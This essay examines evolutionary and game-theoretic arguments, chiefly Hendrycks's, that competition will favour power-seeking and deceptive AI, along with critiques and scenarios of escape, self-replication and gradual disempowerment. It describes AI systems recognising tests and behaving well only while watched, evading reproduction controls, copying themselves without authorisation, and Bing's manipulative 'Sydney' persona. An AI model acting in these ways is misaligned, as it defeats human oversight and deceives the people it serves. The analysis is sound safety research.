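# When equilibrium reasoning about competing AI agents misleads safety arguments

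## Selection, equilibrium and the time before equilibrium

A limit argument infers what AI systems will be like from where competition between them would end if it ran long enough. The best-known example in AI safety concludes that competition will eventually leave mostly systems that seek power and deceive people, even if nobody wants that outcome. Developers copy what works, and companies and governments adopt whatever beats their rivals, so after enough rounds the remaining systems are those that were good at getting copied and adopted.

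Checking an inference like this takes some evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of populations in which the success of a behaviour depends on how everyone else behaves. The earliest example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), is R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why males and females are about equally common even in species such as the northern elephant seal, where most males never mate. A member of the rarer sex can expect more grandchildren than a member of the other, so evolution pushes the population back towards equal numbers. A male's fitness therefore depends on the mix of sexes around him. This reasoning doesn't require genes, and economists also took up the theory, at first to support the predictions of ordinary game theory and to choose between them where a game allows several, as Sandholm recounts in *Evolutionary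 Game Theory* (2007). Their early work kept the biologists' assumption that agents are programmed to behave in fixed ways, but it soon became clear that essentially the same models can describe people who make choices, for instance by imitating successful opponents.

### The premises of the limit argument

The version that Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, defends comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

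1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems inherit much of what made earlier systems successful.
3. Some traits raise the rate at which people, or other AI systems, copy a system or keep it running.
4. Power-seeking and deception are among those traits.
5. Therefore, given enough time, systems that seek power and deceive will prevail.

Power-seeking here means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from control beyond what the assigned task needs. Deception means causing false beliefs in others in a way that makes the deceiver more successful. Neither requires a motive. A cuckoo's egg, for example, has no motive but still deceives the bird that hatches it.

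Premises 1 to 3 restate the Lewontin conditions from biology, named after the geneticist Richard Lewontin: variation, retention and differential fitness. When all three hold, natural selection operates, whether the population consists of finches, web browsers or language models. The first three premises don't determine which traits win, and premise 4 addresses that question. Hendrycks's reasons for premise 4 are fairly intuitive. A system that only appears useful may attract as many users as one that is useful, and a system that is hard to switch off tends to keep running.

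The conclusion then adds a claim about where the whole process ends, which is not in any of the premises. The conclusion can be false even if all four premises are true, because a trait that raises success in one population can lower it in another.

There is decent evidence for variation and inheritance among today's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. Many were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, so they can be placed in family trees. One IBM model, granite-3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct children had offspring, so reproductive success was very uneven. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two siblings resembled each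 other more than a parent and child did, which is odd for asexual reproduction and suggests that models change quickly and tend to change in the same direction.

Laufer and colleagues mostly compared labels and documentation (licences, languages, task tags), which are weak evidence about whether a disposition to deceive passes from one model to the next. The better reason to expect some inheritance of behaviour is how fine-tuning works. In the model trees that *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines, each fine-tuned model has exactly one parent. It starts with a copy of that parent's parameters, the numbers that determine what a model does, and fine-tuning then changes them.

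### Selection, fitness and generations

Selection is change in a population that happens because people or processes copy, keep or fund some types more than others. A type's fitness is its rate of copying or survival, so a fit system need not be good or even useful.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines an AI program's fitness as the computing resources that people choose to allocate to its descendants. People then control fitness completely, but it can still differ from usefulness. If they allocate resources based on conversations with the programs, a program that flatters them may receive as many resources as one that helps them.

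A generation is one round of copying and selection. For AI, that could be a model release, a single training step or a revision of the prompt that tells an agent how to behave, and these differ enormously in length. Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than on clock time, and imagines many AI generations fitting into minutes. So "given enough time" in the conclusion means "given enough generations", and the number of generations in a decade depends heavily on which process is meant.

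### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing alone. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, has to pass a harder test: once nearly everyone uses it, a small number of players using another strategy cannot invade. Write $\pi(a \mid b)$ for the payoff to a player who uses strategy $a$ against an opponent who uses $b$. Then $\sigma$ is an ESS if, for every other strategy $\mu$, either

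$$\pi(\sigma \mid \sigma) > \pi(\mu \mid \sigma),$$

or the two sides are equal and

$$\pi(\sigma \mid \mu) > \pi(\mu \mid \mu).$$

In words, either newcomers do worse than incumbents against incumbents, or the two do equally well against incumbents and newcomers do worse against newcomers.

A small game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a Nash equilibrium can fail to be an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Two players who both choose $S_1$ get 2 each, and every other pairing gives both players 1. If everyone plays $S_2$, a player who switches alone still gets 1, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but players can drift to $S_1$ without losing anything. Once a few have done so, they begin to meet each other, get 2 and spread. This drift cannot start if a lone deviator strictly loses, and such an equilibrium is always an ESS, which gives a quick test for many simple games.

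A game can have one evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), several or none. Standard rock-paper-scissors has none. The concept covers only what happens once a population has reached an ESS. García and Traulsen (2025) write in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that the ESS approach "is silent about the path to get there".

### The replicator equation

To follow the path one needs a rule for how the population changes. The standard one is the replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

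$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j .$$

Here $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population, $f_i$ is that type's fitness and $\bar f$ is the average fitness. A generation-by-generation version multiplies each share by $f_i/\bar f$.

Because of the $x_i$ in front of the bracket, a rare type gains little share at first even if its advantage is large, since it has few copies from which to grow. A type with a share of exactly zero stays at zero, because the equation has no term that introduces new types.

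It also assumes that the population is very large, that luck plays no part, and that payoffs stay fixed. In the simplest applications, agents also meet at random, so the chance of meeting a type equals that type's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same equation follows from a simple rule of imitation, in which each player compares its payoff with that of another player chosen at random and, if the other did better, switches to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. Imitation is arguably the more natural reading for AI, since developers copy competitors whose products are doing well.

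### A game with two end states

Suppose AI agents meet in pairs to do business, and each is either honest or deceptive. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the agent in the left-hand column. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | against honest | against deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| honest | 4 | 0 |
| deceptive | 3 | 2 |

Two honest agents do best because neither spends effort guarding against the other. An honest agent that trusts a deceptive one gets nothing. Two deceptive agents each get something, but less than two honest agents would.

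Both pure strategies are evolutionarily stable because a lone deviator earns strictly less than everyone else. In an all-honest population, a lone deceiver earns 3 while everyone else earns 4. In an all-deceptive population, a lone honest agent earns 0 while everyone else earns 2.

Which one does the population reach? Let $x$ be the honest share. Then

$$f_{\text{honest}} = 4x, \qquad f_{\text{deceptive}} = 3x + 2(1-x) = 2 + x .$$

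Honest agents do better when $4x > 2 + x$, that is, when $x > \tfrac{2}{3}$. Putting these payoffs into the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(3x-2),$$

which is positive above two-thirds and negative below it.

If 70% of agents are honest at the start, honest agents earn 2.8 on average and deceptive ones 2.7, so the honest share rises to about 70.8% after one generation and keeps rising towards 100%. If 60% are honest at the start, honest agents earn 2.4 and deceptive ones 2.6, so the honest share falls to about 58.1% after one generation and keeps falling towards zero. The same rules can therefore make nearly everyone honest or almost nobody, depending on the starting share. At exactly two-thirds honest, both types earn $\tfrac{8}{3}$ and nothing changes, but any small change in the honest share sends the population towards one of these outcomes. That mixture is a Nash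 equilibrium but not an ESS.

A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends in that state. Here, populations that start more than two-thirds honest end up all honest, and those that start below two-thirds end up all deceptive. The outcome is therefore path-dependent, meaning that starting conditions or early events help to decide it even when the rules are the same. If an early shock pushes a population from 70% honest to 65%, the population goes on to become all deceptive, long after the shock has passed. Selection also doesn't protect average earnings here. Every agent earns 4 in the all-honest state and 2 in the all-deceptive state, yet a population that starts at 60% honest still becomes all deceptive, because at each step deceptive agents earn a little more than the honest agents around them.

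*A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local attractors, which draw a system in only from some starting points, from global attractors, which draw it in from all of them. As stated, the limit argument requires the power-seeking and deceptive state to be a global attractor, or close to one, but in this game it is a local attractor.

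The argument would hold if just one payoff changed, so that a deceptive agent earned 5 from an honest partner instead of 3. Deception would then have the higher payoff against every opponent, and any population with even a few deceivers would move towards all-deceptive. That game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The game in the table is a form of the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together or abandon the hunt to chase a hare. In *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), a hunter gets 4 for hunting deer with a partner, 0 for hunting deer alone and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other player does. Skyrms counts it as much the same game if a hare hunter does slightly better when the other player hunts deer, which is the pattern in the table.

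Repeated meetings can turn one of these games into the other. Skyrms starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is always the better choice, then supposes that after each meeting there is a 60% chance of another and that cooperators never again cooperate with someone who has cheated them. Over the whole relationship, two cooperators get 7.5 each and two cheats get 5 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the cooperator with 4. Cooperation is now stable, and the dividing line is again two-thirds. So whether deception is the only end state can depend on how often the same agents deal with each other.

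### Transients, and four ways to be wrong about the end

A transient is what a process does before it settles, if it settles. In the honest/deceptive game, the transient is the whole path from the starting mix to one end or the other. If the mix starts near the two-thirds line, it changes very slowly at first.

Real populations can spend a long time in transients. *Transient phenomena in ecology*, by Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, collects cases in which a population kept to one pattern and then switched abruptly to another without any clear trend in its environment. A laboratory population of beetles held an almost constant density for about 15 generations before it began to swing widely. European voles kept to one pattern for about 60 generations before switching. Anyone who watched for only part of that time could easily have mistaken the pattern for the equilibrium.

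An end-state prediction about AI can fail in four ways, all of which also apply to comforting predictions, such as the prediction that honesty will prevail because it is stable.

- The process never settles. In one model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, agents on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and for some payoffs cooperators and defectors go on invading each other's territory indefinitely. Skyrms, in *Chaos and the explanatory significance of equilibrium*, holds more generally that how much an equilibrium explains depends on the underlying dynamics.
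- There are several end states, as in the honest/deceptive game, and the prediction picks the wrong one.
- Settling takes too long. The end state may be exactly as predicted and still lie beyond any period that matters for a decision. Hastings and colleagues think this is the typical situation in ecology.
- The rules change first. A population that is 80% honest is on its way to all-honest under the payoffs in the table. If a new kind of model then raises the gain from deceiving an honest partner from 3 to 5, the same population turns round and heads for all-deceptive. A better method of catching deceivers could reverse it again.

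## The case that competition will favour power-seeking and deceptive AI

Selection acts on almost anything that people copy, including musical genres and car designs, so selection on AI systems is not alarming by itself. Hendrycks's argument depends on the stronger claims that selection will shape AI more than developers' intentions do and that it will favour selfish systems. A system is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information (code, parameters or habits) at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

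That definition is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, and he also counts AIs that help other AIs but not people. Both his paper and a shorter restatement of the argument, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), include AIs that help people build more capable AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. Much of this behaviour is ordinary commercial success, so it is far easier to argue that competition will favour selfish AIs in this sense than that it will favour deceptive ones, and the claims about deception and power-seeking need separate arguments.

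### How strongly selection would act

Hendrycks expects many AI systems rather than one, because armies, firms and private users want different things and because varied groups tend to decide more accurately than any single member. He also thinks inheritance goes well beyond fine-tuning. A developer who trains a model from scratch still reuses the architectures, data and training environments that worked last time, and competitors can imitate a successful product without seeing its parameters.

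He rests the general case on the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in a population and contains nothing specific to biology. Let $z_i$ measure how strongly system $i$ shows the trait and let $w_i$ be the number of successors it leaves. In its standard form, the equation gives the change in the average trait over one generation as

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

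The first term, selection, is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers any change in the trait between a system and its successors.

Suppose two systems score 0.2 and 0.4 for deceptiveness, and the more deceptive one leaves three successors while the other leaves one. If the successors are exact copies, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.35. If developers retrain every successor so that its score drops by 0.1, the average falls to 0.25, although selection favoured deception just as strongly as in the first case.

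So a population can meet all three Lewontin conditions and still change in the opposite direction from the one selection favours. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a more careful version of the conditions, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. This version requires that variation carry over "without developmental bias", and developers who retrain each new model towards honesty introduce such a bias. The limit argument therefore holds only if their retraining is too weak to overcome selection. Hendrycks expects it to be too weak because developers cannot correct traits they cannot detect, and because corrections that reduce performance put them at a competitive disadvantage.

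### Why developers might not push back hard enough

Volkswagen once installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. Regulators wanted cleaner cars but rewarded cars for passing a test. Hendrycks expects something similar from AI systems that can tell when people are testing them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 systems are deceptive, and that 10 of those recognise tests and behave well during them. Testing removes the other 90, which cuts the deceptive share from 10% to about 1.1%. But repeating the same test removes no more of them, and if the remaining ten have even a slight competitive advantage once in use, their share will grow.

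Hendrycks draws a human parallel from the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, but both persist because people inclined to them hold back when they are likely to be caught. This is less bleak than Hendrycks suggests, because someone who behaves well whenever others might be watching does much less harm than someone who never does. The remaining risk therefore depends heavily on how often people can watch.

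Competition limits what developers can do even when they see a problem. In Hendrycks's scenario, a company at first checks its AI's work carefully. After months without a correction, it drops the checks to save money, then replaces detailed instructions with vague ones, and finally gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose to those that do. People still make these choices, but Hendrycks thinks pressure from rivals largely determines them. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, and thinks nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Critics who regard AI systems as domesticated reject this inference.

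His starkest example is a war. Each side estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its AI weapons if it gives them more autonomy, and a 100% chance of defeat if it holds back while the enemy does not. A government that regards defeat as the end of the nation may well take the 10% risk.

These figures cover only the case in which the enemy has already delegated. If delegating is also the better choice when the enemy holds back, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides delegate. If holding back is better when the enemy does the same, the situation is a stag hunt, like the honest/deceptive game, and both mutual restraint and mutual delegation are stable. Hendrycks calls arms races a collective action problem, which suggests that he has the prisoner's dilemma in mind, but he doesn't argue for the payoffs when the enemy holds back.

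He does offer some history. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later deep-learning program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder for people to understand. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither wanted nor expected. At each step developers accepted less transparency for more capability. This is decent evidence that they will give up some safety properties under competition. It is much weaker evidence about deception, since a system can be opaque without misleading anyone.

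### Why selfish systems would beat cooperative ones

An agent with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The less constrained agent can obey the law most of the time and break it on the few occasions when that is profitable and safe. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better.

This holds if everyone else treats the two agents alike. If customers, partners or courts can tell them apart, the constrained agent may get business that the other doesn't. In the honest/deceptive game, honest agents can do better than deceivers who have every chance to exploit them, if they meet enough other honest agents.

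Biologists know several ways in which selection produces cooperation, and Hendrycks argues that none of them would protect people:

- Reciprocity, in which agents help those who will help them in return, lasts only while people have something to offer. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens.
- Kin selection favours helping a relative when $rb > c$, where $r$ is relatedness, $b$ is the benefit to the relative and $c$ is the cost to the helper. Between people and AI systems, $r$ is close to zero.
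- Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate. But once AIs do everything better, a mixed group gains nothing from its human members and loses to groups made up only of AIs.

All of these could make AI systems cooperate with one another, which he thinks would leave people worse off.

Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity might give AI systems a reason to cooperate with people while they are about as capable as we are. His reasoning therefore allows for a period of cooperation before the selfish end state, but he does not estimate how long it would last.

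Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent systems would be more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. He thinks each of these might be true, but that it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on all three.

His purest end-state claim is what he calls fitness convergence. If some AI systems can edit their own values, those that come to value their own propagation above everything else will outcompete the rest, until no other value is left. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this picture of long-run competition between values, since an agent can compete hard for the sake of many different goals.)

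### Hendrycks's hedges, remedies and time scale

Hendrycks allows that altruistic AIs might be the fittest, or that people might control fitness forever, though he considers both unlikely by default. In the appendix he also concedes that power-seeking, collusion and self-preservation can each lower fitness. For example, an agent that hoards resources may do worse than one that spends them on creating other agents, and a system obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession. He also notes that stable populations in nature often include both organisms that deceive others and organisms that don't.

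These concessions considerably weaken premise 4 of the limit argument, from the claim that power-seeking and deception raise fitness to the claim that they sometimes do. A stable mixture with a minority of deceivers would also be a very different end state from one in which deceivers prevail.

Hendrycks expects each remedy to have flaws, so he proposes using several together. Developers could train systems on better objectives, such as by simulating a "moral parliament" in which delegates for rival moral theories bargain and vote. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions, and build tools for inspecting a network's internal workings. AIs could form a coalition, which he calls a Leviathan, to restrain any member that tries to dominate. This would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if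 the coalition turned against people. Hendrycks also wants AI to be regulated like aviation, no rights for AI systems for the next several decades, and enough cooperation between companies and between nations to remove the competitive pressure.

Hendrycks wants people to prepare the technical basis for a Leviathan early, because unsafe choices become hard to undo once a technology depends on them, as happened with the internet's weak security. This argument implies that the outcome depends on early choices. He is therefore best read as predicting where competition will end if nobody intervenes, which is a weaker claim than saying it must end there.

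He gives no date, but reports that many leading researchers expect AIs to surpass humans in many ways within a few decades or sooner. He says the strength of selection depends on how fast systems adapt, how many varied systems there are and how intense the competition is. His claims about reciprocity, kinship and fitness convergence concern the end state and rest mainly on biological analogy. His claims about delegation, arms races and tests, which concern how that state comes about, are better supported because people have already behaved in roughly these ways with other technologies.

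### Evolvable AI: breeding and escape

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, applies the biology more directly. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. In its breeder scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In its ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from the open environment where the systems operate.

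Thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, but selection may make AI systems harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, attributes this difference to the traits being selected. Breeders mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect people's control over their reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at opening gates. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

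In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI can judge a system only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests miss rare catastrophes. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, testers who run 10,000 independent trials have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

The most general claim is that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape from it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a control stops 99.9% of ordinary systems from leaving a successor in each generation, but one system in a million can evade it. After two generations, about one ordinary system is left for each evader, and from then on the evaders' descendants dominate.

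But if the original million contains no evader and none arises in those two generations, the control works. The biological rule describes which variants gain when control is imperfect, but it doesn't give the probability that an escaping variant ever appears. Tight control leaves fewer systems in which one could arise.

Müller and colleagues give a reason to expect AI systems to acquire such variants quickly. Bacteria can pick up resistance genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* recounts their argument that a language model could similarly predict what functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find existing code for them and incorporate it. A lineage would not have to wait for a lucky mutation, and it could pass on improvements it had acquired. Such borrowing could also introduce new types, which the replicator equation leaves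 out.

None of this requires human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. On this account, the important threshold is efficient self-replication with heritable variation, because a system that reached it would sooner or later divert resources that people need. Even Maarten Boudry, a critic of this account who holds that AI systems are domesticated rather than feral, agrees in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the debate focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence.

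Müller and colleagues cite experiments that bear on how close current systems are to this threshold. In these experiments, AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers, though Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model did reproduce with heritable variation, but its environment supplied the execution, training and sampling, much as a host cell supplies machinery to a virus. One lineage in that study stopped evolving when it copied itself perfectly, because it no longer produced any variation for selection to act on, which suggests a limit on the process.

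In their reply, Müller and colleagues describe a different route from Hendrycks's. They allow that ordinary training may produce deception first. Deception then gives a system leverage over people, which helps it gain further abilities, including replication with variation. Uncontrolled evolution begins only after that, so deception can help cause it instead of resulting from it. If so, evidence that present models deceive would support this route without showing that competition among AIs favours deceivers.

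They expect evolvable AI "soon" but don't say how many years away it is, and they warn that any speculation about the time scale should be made with restrained confidence. They argue from the precautionary principle that governments should act without waiting for certainty. Their first remedy is centralised human control over AI reproduction, which they say must be absolute and complete.

That demand follows from their claim about imperfect control, but it sets a standard that few regulators in any field have met. It is also unclear exactly what regulators should control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings, but object that nobody can use it to govern AI without a reproducible way to measure when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to matter.

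### Competition without a malicious agent

Both of these arguments predict what AI systems will be like. A related family of arguments is about what happens to people, and these arguments don't require AI systems to scheme or seek power.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that keep their direction whichever agents carry out the steps. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler rejoins them. Critch thinks competitive pressure to produce could work the same way, with far worse results.

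In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, in deals too fast for banks and regulators to follow, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People are content for a long time because goods are cheap and redundancy payments are generous. By the time they recognise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The machines then gradually use up or destroy resources such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

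Critch retells the story twice, and every version ends in human extinction. In the first retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the second, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch in effect claims that this outcome has a very large basin of attraction, since the order of events hardly matters. The stories illustrate the claim but cannot test it, because Critch wrote the same ending into all of them. They also all assume that slower producers lose and that no agreement to slow down holds. They leave it unclear why an efficient company would stop passing its gains to human owners, since competition to produce doesn't by itself determine who gets the product.

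If Critch is right about the structure, shutting down or fixing one AI system would achieve little, because another would take over its role. He therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure and design more cooperative ways for companies and countries to interact, as well as work on the goals of individual systems.

Critch claims only that at least a few such processes could threaten humanity. He says that some are beneficial, endorsing competition among private regulators as a possible example, and that races to the top on safety have precedents in other industries. His stories unfold at very different speeds. In one, machines replace nearly all the workers at the leading companies within a few years. In another, a company releases software for building automated organisations on day 1. These organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and some of them begin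 covering the Earth with factories in the second year. Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain in more detail how people could lose influence even if AI capabilities improve only in small steps. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people, a dependence that AI could remove.

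In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI takes over most work, less of this money reaches workers, and companies produce for whoever receives it instead. Firms that insist on close human oversight also become uncompetitive.

States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and must therefore keep them reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits with "rentier states", which live largely on revenue from resources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to citizens. The comparison is useful, but the order of events also matters, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

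Their account of culture comes closest to the evolutionary argument. Harmful ideologies have always needed people to carry them, so those that badly damaged their communities tended to die out along with those communities. An ideology that AI systems can create, store and spread doesn't need human carriers, so it could survive even if it destroyed the communities that adopted it.

Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The trait spread because machines reproduce it easily. Commercial developers have since modified their products to suppress the persona, so people successfully selected against a trait that they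 could see and disliked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments try to correct the economy, or voters try to correct the government, each correction may move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer go hungry, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

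The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food. Most of its premises concern how disempowerment would happen. The premises about the end state are that those who resist delegating to AI eventually lose out to those who don't, and that the loss of influence becomes effectively irreversible. The case for irreversibility is that past regimes needed human labour and obedience, which limited how badly they could treat people before collapsing, and that automated institutions would lack this limit. This mechanism for lock-in is plausible, but there is no historical example to test it on.

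Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about what could or might happen, and they give no dates. They admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts assume, explicitly or implicitly, that technical progress continues without interruption. A long plateau could leave people with a substantial share of the work, and so with some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues argue they could lose.

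If progress does continue, early experience could be badly misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who saw only the rise in wages as AI spread might reasonably conclude that the process was going well.

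## The case that AI systems are bred, not wild

Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that his conclusion depends on ignoring the difference. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least keep it from breeding. Dogs meet all three Lewontin conditions, since they vary, partly inherit their temperament, and differ in how many puppies they leave, but selection has made these breeds less aggressive.

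The Price equation allows for this. In the earlier example, the two systems score 0.2 and 0.4 for deceptiveness. Suppose developers now make three successors from the more honest system and one from the other. If each successor inherits its parent's score exactly, the average falls from 0.3 to 0.25. The sign of the selection term depends on what the selectors reward.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a broad sense to show that AI development counts as natural selection, then appeals to the selfishness of animals, which comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which animals reproduce. The charge seems right about his appeals to nature. It doesn't refute his arguments about misleading tests and pressure from rivals, because in those he already assumes that people do the selecting.

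### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich take the idea of a Darwinian space from Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose version of the Lewontin conditions Hendrycks also uses. The space arranges evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately they copy, whether small changes in design have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are clear cases of natural selection. Others are marginal, such as empires, which grow and shrink without a clear moment of reproduction, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't vary.

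AI development is unusual on several of these dimensions. Companies borrow from competitors, so one system can descend from several companies' work, and engineers often redesign whole systems instead of making small changes. Most importantly, people with some understanding of the technology choose which variants to try and which to keep.

Only human choice gives the conclusion much support, because a developer who notices a dangerous trait can select against it. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics. A large redesign can make a system either more selfish or less selfish.

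Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control which members reproduce, and as feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems easily count as domesticated because people control which models are used to develop new ones. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models.

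But developers can have complete control over reproduction with little idea of what they are selecting. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers, because they keep whatever produces the behaviour they want without knowing how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked like this for millennia. It sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but breeders who knew nothing about genes could still select for the traits they wanted.

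The history of domestication is messier than this reply suggests. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) says that people commonly see domestication as a human achievement, but domestic species came from a wider range of interactions, and no existing definition reliably separates domestic from non-domestic populations. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance* (2026) recounts Darwin's view that "unconscious selection", which changes a breed without anyone intending it, had played a fundamental role. Darwin also thought that natural selection would inevitably continue in environments that people had made. A species can therefore live under human control for a long time and still acquire traits that nobody chose.

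Boudry and Friederich argue against the prediction that market competition will by default make AI selfish and hungry for dominance. They don't claim that domesticated AI would necessarily be safe. Some breeders select dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

### What selection acts on

An animal has to stay alive to reproduce, so its abilities evolved because they helped its ancestors survive and breed. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) argues that AI development lacks this pressure to survive. Selection acts on parameters, network designs, training data and training procedures, based on task performance. Even a network that performs badly can be improved, because training uses its errors to adjust the parameters.

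There may be no lasting system to preserve. Many AI products combine dozens of models that software starts for one task and then shuts down. Copies of a model working in different places can also pool what they learn, so knowledge accumulates even though no copy persists.

This is a good description of a training run. It fits competition between finished models less well, because companies deploy some models and drop others, partly according to how users respond. Drexler compares this selection to breeding domestic animals. He expects it to favour systems that please people, possibly with catastrophic results, much as social media companies harmed their users by optimising their algorithms for engagement. He accepts that language models can learn to imitate people who pursue power or fear death, but thinks developers can change such habits more easily than a drive that organises everything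 an animal does.

Drexler says that his opponents must show that dangerous autonomy emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he need only show that some designs avoid it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence inevitably brings a will to survive. It isn't enough to answer the limit argument, because Hendrycks can agree that safe designs exist and still predict that they will lose. Drexler would also have to show that people will keep choosing the safe designs.

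### The 2026 exchange

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. They think some current techniques are moving towards the latter. Boudry disagreed in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and Quillette ran a version of it in May 2026. He then condensed the essay into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July with a reply from Müller and colleagues. Boudry agrees with them that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thinks they overstate how close it is.

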